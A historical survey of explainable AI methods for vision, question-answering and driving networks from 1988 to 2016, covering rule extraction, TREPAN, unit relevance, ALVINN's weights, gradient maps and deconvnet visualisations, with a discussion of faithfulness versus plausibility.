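# Explainable AI for vision, language and driving, 1988 to 2020

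## What it means to explain a network that sees, answers questions or drives

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI model produced an output. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody can find the reason for an output by reading instructions that a programmer wrote. The field has never settled its vocabulary. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, found no generally accepted definition of explainable AI, and four years later Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, still found the meaning of "explanation" partly obscure. This report's working definition of an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output.

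Many systems operate without explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, arguing that explanations are unnecessary where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has validated the system. Explanations are needed when designers cannot fully specify what they want and therefore cannot test for it. Driving is a clear example because nobody can list every situation a car will meet.

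### Three kinds of network

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. An image classifier turns that grid into the name of a category through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images in the 2010s, the weights form a small filter that slides across the picture. The resulting grid of responses, called a feature map, has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The pattern may be an edge in an early layer and something like a wheel in a late one. The last layer produces a class score for each category, and the classifier outputs the category with the highest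 score.

Training adjusts the network's weights using a gradient, which lists how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. Many explanation methods use the same calculation with other quantities. If S(x) is the score for "bus" on image x, then ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how fast that score changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter.

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question in ordinary language. One part of the network turns the image into features, another turns the words into numbers, and a third combines them and scores candidate answers. Many VQA models also compute weights that set how much each image region contributes to the combination. These weights form an attention map when displayed over the image. In the 2010s the candidates were usually the most common answers in the training data, which made the model a classifier with two inputs. Such a model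 can rely on language priors, which are regularities in how questions pair with answers. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is it safe to" have the answer "no", the model can score well on them without using the image.

Driving systems are either modular or end-to-end. A modular system passes information through separate programs for perception, localization, planning and control. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*). When a modular car makes a mistake, an engineer can trace it to a specific fault, such as an object that the perception module missed. An end-to-end system replaces these programs with one network that maps camera images directly to steering or other controls. Developers mostly train it to imitate recordings of human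 drivers. It has far fewer parts to build, but it gives engineers few intermediate outputs to inspect.

### One street scene

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen photographs a city street. A bus is pulling out from its stop into the car's lane, the car in front has its brake lights on, and a woman is waiting at the kerb. Given this picture, an image classifier outputs "bus", a VQA model asked "Is it safe to cross?" outputs "no", and an end-to-end driving model outputs a command to brake. All three outputs are correct, but none includes a reason.

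A heat map scores each region of the input by its importance to one output. For the braking command, the colour might be strong over the front of the bus and the brake lights ahead, and faint over the woman. For the classifier, it might cover the bus, or it might cover the bus shelter, which would be a warning that the network could call an empty bus stop a bus. A heat map shows only locations, so a bright patch on the bus could equally come from a network that responds to large vehicles or one that responds to the colour red. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter most. Such a claim can be tested by erasing the region with the highest score and checking whether the output changes.

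A sentence such as "the car brakes because a bus is pulling into its lane" is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it names the object and the event that a heat map leaves out. How it relates to the network's computation depends entirely on how the developers produced it, which readers can't tell from the wording.

A rule such as "if a vehicle is entering the lane less than 20 metres ahead, brake" covers scenes that no camera has recorded yet, and a computer can execute it. A rule set or decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) fitted to imitate a network is a surrogate model. Its fidelity is the share of test cases on which it gives the same output as the network. A surrogate that agrees with the driving model on 940 of 1,000 test pictures has a fidelity of 94%, though the other 60 may be the ones that matter to an accident investigator. Jacovi and Goldberg point out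 that fidelity tests assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, but a surrogate could reach the same outputs through different reasoning.

A concept score assigns a number to a property that people can name. For the braking command, the score might be 0.7 for "vehicle entering lane" and 0.1 for "red light". In most methods a person chooses the list of concepts beforehand, so a cause missing from the list gets no score.

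### When the explanation enters, and how much it covers

Most such explanations are post hoc, meaning that researchers compute them for a finished model that was trained without regard to explainability. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose computation passes through steps a person can read. For example, a VQA model might first write a small program (find the bus, check whether it is moving, answer) and then run it. A modular driving system is also interpretable by design, at least in the outputs passed between its modules.

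Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model with readable steps still needs checking, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc method. For example, a step labeled "find the bus" could in practice respond to bus shelters.

Explanations also differ in scope. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) use the standard terms local for explanations of one prediction ("Why did the car brake here?") and global for explanations of the whole model ("When does this model brake?"). Heat maps are nearly always local. Rule sets are usually global, but a surrogate can also be local. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour on slightly altered copies of a single input. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) treat as a separate category explanations of what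 information a layer or hidden unit represents, regardless of the network's output.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Suppose the VQA model in the street scene answers "no" with the sentence "because a bus is pulling out" and a heat map that highlights the bus. Most people would accept that explanation. But the model also answers "no" to the same question when shown an empty street or a plain grey rectangle. Its answer comes from the language prior and the bus has no part in it, so the explanation is unfaithful even though it describes the street correctly. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on explanations in vision-language tasks, also distinguishes a good argument for the right answer from a faithful account of how the model reached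 it.

One common method is prone to this failure. Developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then use it to give a reason for each of the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such a system mainly produces plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the legal consequences depend on it.

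They also hold that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decided. The argument seems right about people who inspect and rate explanations, but it does not apply to experiments on the model, such as the swap to an empty street.

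*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### Three demands

People who ask for explainable networks generally want explanations that are readable and faithful, and a model that stays as accurate as it would have been otherwise. Some researchers measure readability by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output, with or without an explanation.

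Printing every parameter and operation of a network would explain it faithfully, as Gilpin and colleagues note, but the result would be too long for anyone to read. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and executes about ten billion operations to classify one picture. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years to get through them. Any explanation short enough to use must therefore leave almost everything out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is unachievable and that the field should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

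A recent preprint puts part of this conflict into mathematics. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful only if a program could compute from it, to any precision, how probable each output of the model is for a given input. Length stands in for readability, since nobody can read an enormously long text. They measure the difficulty of the task by Kolmogorov complexity: C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns input x into output y. Leaving aside terms of logarithmic size or smaller, they prove that

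average log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ average C(y | x)

where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the true outputs. If those outputs are complex, either the model predicts poorly or its completely faithful explanation is long. How much this matters depends on the task. The complexity of an essay or a generated picture can be very large. A label from a list of 1,000 categories takes about ten bits to write down, so for a classifier that handles one image at a time the inequality excludes next to nothing. For the networks in the street scene, the sheer count of operations remains the better argument.

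Building readable steps into a model can reduce its accuracy. A modular driving system typically reduces other vehicles to three-dimensional boxes, and later modules cannot recover what the boxes omit. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. An end-to-end network could learn to use the reflection, but a planner that receives only a list of boxes could not. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) states the general principle that intermediate decisions can only lose information. But this principle concerns the best performance possible in theory. The same paper concedes that end-to-end models need large networks and large datasets, and it recommends a design between the modular and end-to-end extremes. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers disputed whether readable models lose accuracy in practice.

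### Why 1988, and why 2020

The year 1988 is a convenient starting point because three papers that year dealt with what a trained network had learned. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and suggested that one may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. In *Connectionist expert systems*, Gallant used networks as the knowledge base of expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice and can justify it. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described a network that steered a van, and interpreted its hidden units as filters for roads and road edges.

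Other starting points would work equally well. Mozer and Smolensky cite a cluster analysis of a network from 1987. Mattioli and colleagues recount that MYCIN, an earlier expert system that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, could already answer questions about its reasoning. Schwalbe and Finzel trace the idea of an AI system that people can understand to 1958, but date the first attempts to make neural networks transparent to the 1990s.

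The year 2020 is an equally rough boundary. After it, the systems that needed explaining changed with the arrival of large vision-language models, which are networks trained on huge collections of pictures and text. One such model can name the bus, answer the question about crossing and write a paragraph defending its answer. Such fluent text makes the problem of plausibility more serious. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human ratings may work against faithful accounts of their own outputs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes explanation through conversation with the model, but accepts that this may be an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation. Driving research has changed less. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *End-to-End Learning vs.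 Modular Architectures* (2026) still divide the field into modular and end-to-end systems, and still count interpretability among the main difficulties of end-to-end systems.

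## 1988 to 2004: reading hidden units and extracting rules

The first AI programs that gave reasons for their output were expert systems, which used if-then rules supplied by specialists rather than neural networks. MYCIN, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs in the 1970s, worked backwards from a goal, such as establishing what kind of infection a patient had. It checked the conditions of the rules that could establish this and asked the doctor for any missing facts. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply, translated into English. Each further WHY brought up the next step in the chain, up to the original goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explained the motive in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, writing that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain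 its actions.

These replays were faithful because the rule on the screen was the one the program had used. They were less effective at persuading people that the rule was right. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, give the example of a MYCIN rule under which an infected patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Nothing in MYCIN explained why the valley was linked to the fungus, so the program could cite the rule but not justify it. Critics in the late 1980s used the term "recap-as-explanation myth" for the idea that such a replay is enough.

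Being able to explain its decisions did not get MYCIN into hospitals. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical systems, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. But they also list practical obstacles that would probably have been enough to keep MYCIN out on their own: the wards had no computer terminals, someone had to type in all the patient data, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

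### From written rules to extracted rules

Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988 replaced the specialists' rules with a network trained on examples. This automated building the knowledge base, but it removed the rules that a program like MYCIN could replay to explain its conclusions. Gallant therefore added a routine that extracted rules from a simple network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, regards this routine as the origin of the rule extraction field.

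El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe a common approach to extracting rules from single units. An algorithm takes one unit at a time and searches for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch it on. Suppose a unit in a driving network switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 3.5, and has three yes-or-no inputs: "vehicle entering lane" with weight 3, "brake lights ahead" with weight 2 and "wet road" with weight 1. No single input suffices. A vehicle entering the lane together with brake lights gives 5, and a vehicle together with a wet road gives 4, but brake lights on a wet road give only 3. The unit's behaviour therefore amounts to two rules:

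- IF vehicle entering lane AND brake lights ahead THEN on
- IF vehicle entering lane AND wet road THEN on

The algorithm repeats this for every hidden and output unit, then substitutes the rules into one another until they connect the network's inputs directly to its outputs. The search is difficult because a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has up to 2ⁿ input combinations, which is 8 for the unit above but over a million for a unit with 20 inputs.

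### What a unit contributes

Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization, published in the same year, started from a different question: which units does the network need? Large outgoing weights are a poor guide. As Mozer and Smolensky explain, the effects of several large weights can cancel out, the units that receive them may already be so close to their maximum that more input changes nothing, or the unit may have nearly the same activity on every example and so carry no information. They defined the relevance of unit i by what happens when it is gone:

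ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error on the training set. A large positive value means that the network does much worse without the unit.

Computing this exactly is expensive, because it takes a complete pass through the training set for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this by imagining a valve on each unit, a coefficient αᵢ that multiplies the unit's activity before it reaches the next layer:

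oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

Here oⱼ is the activity of unit j in the next layer, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and f is the function that the receiving unit applies to its sum. With αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and with αᵢ = 0 it might as well not exist. Relevance is then the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. If the error changed along a straight line between those two points, its slope at αᵢ = 1 would be enough to work out the difference:

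ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

The same backward calculation that trains a network computes this derivative for all units at once, without moving any valves. The straight-line assumption can fail, however, when closing a valve a little has almost no effect but closing it completely has a large one.

Their simplest test had four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output. Input A always matched the correct output, so a network could solve the task by using A alone. B and C were partly correlated with the output (0.6 and 0.2), and D was uncorrelated. These are the averages over 100 training runs:

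| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Approximate relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The relevance values single out A, whereas the weights suggest that the network relied mostly on A but also somewhat on B and C. A's exact relevance was 5.36 and its approximate relevance was 0.46, so the approximation is useful for ranking units but not for measuring how much each one matters. Mozer and Smolensky's procedure required only the ranking.

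In a second test, the choice of error measure reversed the ranking of the hidden units. The output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. Networks with two hidden units learned to use one for the first case, the general rule, and the other for the second, the exception. When Mozer and Smolensky measured error by the absolute difference from the target, relevance was correctly higher for the rule unit (1.49) than for the exception unit (0.17). When they used the squared difference, the exception unit came out slightly ahead, 0.033 to 0.029. The slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, so the cases the network had learned best added almost nothing to the relevance scores.

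Without the exception unit, the network follows one simple rule and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. That is about 94%, close to the 95% accuracy they were willing to accept for a simpler network.

To make larger networks readable, researchers trained a network, removed its least relevant unit, retrained it and repeated. In one task, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the answer. The trained network used nearly all of them, although either of two pairs was sufficient: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. All 100 runs of the procedure ended with one of these pairs, whereas random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. The resulting two-feature rule describes the trimmed and retrained network, but it is wrong as an explanation of the original network, which also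 used other features.

### Reading a steering network's weights

ALVINN, the network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, had 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range-finder image of 8 by 32, and one unit that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last supplied the light-or-dark input for the next image. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road pictures. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather.

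ALVINN had more than 36,000 weights, but each hidden unit had one weight for each camera pixel, so Pomerleau could arrange a unit's weights in the same grid as the image and view them as a picture. Brightness raises the unit's activity where the weights are positive and lowers it where they are negative.

The patterns he saw in the hidden units depended on the roads used in training. When these all had the same width, a typical hidden unit acted as a filter for whole roads. The one he describes in detail responded to two light-coloured roads, one slightly to the left and the other straight ahead or slightly to the right. Its remaining weights supported this reading. Obstacles at the sides of the range-finder image raised its activity, obstacles in the middle lowered it, and its connections to the outputs favoured two groups of directions, slight left and slight right.

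When the training roads varied widely in width, a typical unit detected only the left edge of the road. One filter can't match roads of every width. But the left edge alone doesn't fix the steering direction, so the unit supported a wide range of directions, and units that detected the right edge were needed to narrow that range. Pomerleau counted it as an advantage that the data, not the programmer, determined which features mattered.

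An experiment supported one of these readings. The range-finder weights were small, which suggested that the network made little use of that sensor. Pomerleau replaced its signal with a constant picture of an obstacle-free scene, and the van drove no worse. His evidence for the road and edge filters was weaker, because it rested on agreement between different sets of weights, and Mozer and Smolensky had just shown that weights can mislead.

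Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later ALVINN that learned from a person's driving in about five minutes and reached 20 miles per hour. It had five hidden units, few enough to print all their weights side by side at several points during training. On a two-lane highway, the printed weights showed diagonal bands, which Pomerleau identified as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge. On single-lane roads, the units responded to road edges and to road-shaped areas of even brightness.

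Small networks with image-shaped inputs were a favourable case for weight diagrams. Shultz and Elman noted that such diagrams occasionally provide interesting insights, but that what stands out most is often their complexity and how much they vary between networks that learned the same task. Touretzky and Pomerleau wrote about hidden units for readers of the computer magazine BYTE in *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (1989), and later published *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993). Sensitivity analysis generally means changing an input in a controlled way and recording how much some quantity changes. For a hidden unit in a steering network, one could slide a road across the picture from left to right and plot the unit's activity at each position. The plot would show the unit's behaviour directly, including cases where large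 weights cancel out.

### TREPAN: questioning the network

By the mid-1990s researchers had many ways to extract rules, but most placed requirements on the network's architecture or training. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presented TREPAN, a method without such requirements. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input, without examining its internals, and builds a decision tree that gives the same answers.

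The algorithm first discards the correct labels of the training examples and replaces them with the network's outputs, because the tree has to imitate the network and not the world. It then grows the tree one node at a time. Ordinary tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the node where the tree stands to gain the most fidelity, using the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

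where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases and agrees on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.

To expand a node, the algorithm needs examples from which to choose a good question. An ordinary tree learner runs out of them quickly. If 303 patients split evenly at four successive questions, each group at the bottom contains about 19. TREPAN can invent more examples by drawing random values for each feature, keeping only combinations that would reach the node, and using the network to classify them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real and invented cases for each question. However, TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how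 often its values occur in the training data, and ignores how features go together, so some invented patients may be medically impossible.

The questions take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true if at least two of the three conditions hold. This form is more compact than AND and OR, which need three combinations to express a 2-of-3 question and 252 to express a 5-of-10 question. TREPAN starts with the best question about a single feature, then tries adding conditions, with or without raising m, as long as the question separates the classes better. A branch ends when further queries indicate that almost all cases reaching it belong to one class. The user also sets a limit on the size of the whole tree, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

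Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and telling the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. All figures are averages on test data:

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
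|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 13 | 57 | 64 | 15 |
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Questions in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Questions in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. The gain seems to come from learning from the network, not from TREPAN's m-of-n questions. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, a tree learner that uses m-of-n questions but doesn't learn from a network, and it was less accurate than TREPAN on every task (74.6% on heart disease, for example).

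Craven and Shavlik admitted that they had no good way to measure how comprehensible a tree is, so they counted its parts. They didn't ask anyone to read the trees. TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's, but each question listed more conditions. On the promoter task, TREPAN's trees contained 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for C4.5. On the protein-coding task, they contained 36, compared with 155 for C4.5. TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, which is a fairly small loss for reducing a network to about ten questions.

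### Four criteria, two of them in conflict

In the same year, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, put the assessment of extracted rules on a common footing. As Zhou summarizes their framework, it has four criteria:

- Fidelity is, as before, the rules' agreement with the network.
- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
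- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify test cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

All four measures can be computed without asking a person anything, which made them practical but limited what they could establish. Consistency, for instance, compares only outputs. The two solutions to the toy-train task count as perfectly consistent on those trains, although one rule concerns long cars and triangular loads and the other concerns open cars and white wheels.

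Zhou's objection was that fidelity and accuracy can pull against each other. Write h(x) for the correct answer on a test case x, f_N(x) for the network's answer and f_R(x) for the answer of the rules. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Extracted rules can match both the network and the correct answer when the network is right, but at most one of them when it is wrong. Suppose a network makes 10 errors on 100 test cases, and the rules agree with it on the 90 cases it gets right and on 6 of its errors, but give the correct answer on the other 4. Their accuracy is 94%, better than the network's 90%, and their fidelity, or agreement with the network, is 96%. Raising fidelity to 100% would mean reproducing those 4 errors, which would lower accuracy to 90%. Zhou noted that many researchers had found extracted rules to be more accurate than the network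 they came from, so this conflict did occur in practice.

Zhou attributed the conflict between fidelity and accuracy to the field's confusion of two goals. One is to get an accurate and readable classifier, with the network only a tool for producing it. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks and argued that it should ignore fidelity. The other, rule extraction *for* neural networks, aims to explain how a particular network behaves. Accuracy is irrelevant to that goal, and rules that improve on the network are undesirable because they misrepresent its behavior.

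On the promoter data, the TREPAN tree gave the correct answer in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%. A stretch of DNA either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The published averages therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of all cases, and the reverse in about 8.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, and the tree reproduced only about 40% of those errors. The tree might satisfy a biologist who wanted a readable promoter test, but it would be less help to one who wanted to know why the network fails.

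Zhou's division seems right. A person who asks why a car braked wants an explanation of the network that was driving it, so a surrogate that drives better doesn't answer the question.

### Why the work faded

Mueller and colleagues describe an "explainability winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when researchers produced little new work on explanation. They attribute it to the decline of expert systems and to general scepticism about whether AI could produce useful tools. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives a commercial reason for the decline: expert systems needed specialized hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. It adds that neural networks were also out of academic fashion by the 1990s.

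The winter fits expert systems better than neural networks. Mueller and colleagues base it on a yearly count of the publications they gathered for their review. El Mekkaoui and colleagues collected 89 papers on rule extraction from feedforward networks (in which signals run only from input to output) and found that many were from the 1990s and that the number declined only afterwards. TREPAN and the four criteria both date from what was supposedly the start of the winter, and a major conference held a workshop on rule extraction in 1996. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the later decline may reflect reduced interest in neural networks themselves.

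But when neural networks came back in the 2010s, rule extraction did not regain anything like its former prominence. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that the deep-learning literature rarely mentions it. Similar methods survive under names such as knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another, often with no reference to explanation. The technical reasons for rule extraction's decline are probably more important than changes in fashion.

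Searching for input combinations already took a lot of computation for networks with a few dozen inputs. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from trained networks is in many cases NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every instance. Images allow far more combinations. If each of the 960 camera pixels in ALVINN could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ possible pictures, a number with 289 digits.

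Extracting rules unit by unit assumes that each hidden unit is either on or off and stands for something a person could name. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that networks instead learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode a concept and each unit helps encode many concepts. ALVINN's filter for two roads at once was a mild example. Most of the methods El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. DeepRED extended rule extraction to networks with more layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

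TREPAN does not examine the inside of the network, but it depends on generating plausible inputs. Random values for age and blood pressure usually describe a possible patient, but random pixel values produce static, and a network's outputs on static reveal little about how it processes images of streets.

Even a correct rule about pixels would be hard to use, because rules need inputs that people can name, and images supplied only pixel values. Each input in the heart-disease data was a fact about a patient, so a doctor could understand a rule built from such inputs. A rule like "If pixel 412 is darker than 0.3 and pixel 413 is brighter than 0.6, steer left" means nothing to a driver, and it may stop working if the camera moves by the width of a pixel. It would still score as highly comprehensible if measured by the number of rules and conditions.

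El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that surrogates that treat the network as a black box, as TREPAN does, suit deep networks best, though they warn that these remain approximations. Of the 81 distinct methods in their review, 78 explain a whole network and three explain a single output. LIME and other later surrogate methods for images differ mainly in scope, as most describe the network's behaviour around one picture at a time.

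## 2009 to 2016: gradient pictures and class activation maps

Rules about single pixels are unreadable, but the results of any calculation that returns one number per pixel can be displayed as a picture. Pomerleau had inspected ALVINN's weights this way. From 2009, researchers made such pictures for a model's individual outputs and for units deep inside a network, and pictures became the usual way to explain image classifiers.

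### A gradient for each decision

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to know which features mattered for one particular input, not for the model as a whole. Their answer was the gradient of the predicted probability:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the positive class. The vector η has one entry per input feature, which is positive if an increase in the feature would raise the probability.

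One of their classifiers distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels, so the gradient had 256 entries and formed an image of the same size. For a 2, this image showed the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an 8. The classifier gave no probabilities, so they computed the gradient on a surrogate model, which disagreed with the classifier on 2% of the test images.

In a chemical task, the model predicted whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures, so its gradients could be checked against what chemists knew. Nine of ten substructures that chemists had linked to mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five that counteract them had negative ones. Epoxides are among the harmful substructures, but their gradients were close to zero in steroids, which chemists already knew to be immune to their effect. A single ranking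 of features for the whole model would not have shown this exception.

However, a gradient describes only small changes. Where the model is most certain, the probability is at its peak and the gradient is zero, even though the features matter. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives at such points, but these are also zero if the probability is flat over a whole region.

### Images that excite a unit

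In the same year, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for ways to interpret units in the upper layers of a network. Their method, activation maximisation, searches for the image that excites a unit most:

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activity on image x. The search starts from some image, computes the gradient of the activity with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout.

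Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For a class with score S, they maximised

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where I is the image and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the score because the class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The resulting pictures combined several aspects of a class in one image.

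*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) produced more recognisable pictures by adding further constraints on the image. These pictures are harder to interpret as evidence about the network, because some of what makes them recognisable comes from the constraints.

### Running a network backwards

In 2012 a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of about 16%, compared with 26% for the best entry that wasn't a convolutional network. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct category is missing from the model's five best guesses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that researchers could improve such networks only by trial and error without knowing why they worked.

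They also thought activation maximisation insufficient, because one ideal image doesn't show how far an input can vary while the unit still responds. Their alternative, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, starts from a real photograph. It takes one activation in a feature map, sets all others in that layer to zero and works back towards the pixels in three steps per layer:

1. Unpooling reverses max pooling, in which the classifier keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. The deconvnet puts the value back where it came from, using a location, called a switch, that it recorded on the way up.
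2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the activity in the layer below.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer map responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

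The pictures also showed faults in AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters picked out very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when samples are too far apart. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels the filters moved at a time. They reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%, and top-1 error from 40.5% to 38.4%.

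In this case explanation improved accuracy, and the gain is real whether or not the pictures were faithful, because it was measurable on images outside the training set. It is less certain how much of the gain came from the pictures, since the new network's denser middle-layer connections may also have contributed. Only the diagnosis of the second layer depended on the deconvnet, because first-layer filters act directly on pixels and anyone can view them without it.

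### Covering part of the image

In their other test, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This test requires no access to the network's interior. Mozer and Smolensky had tested units in much the same way, by removing them.

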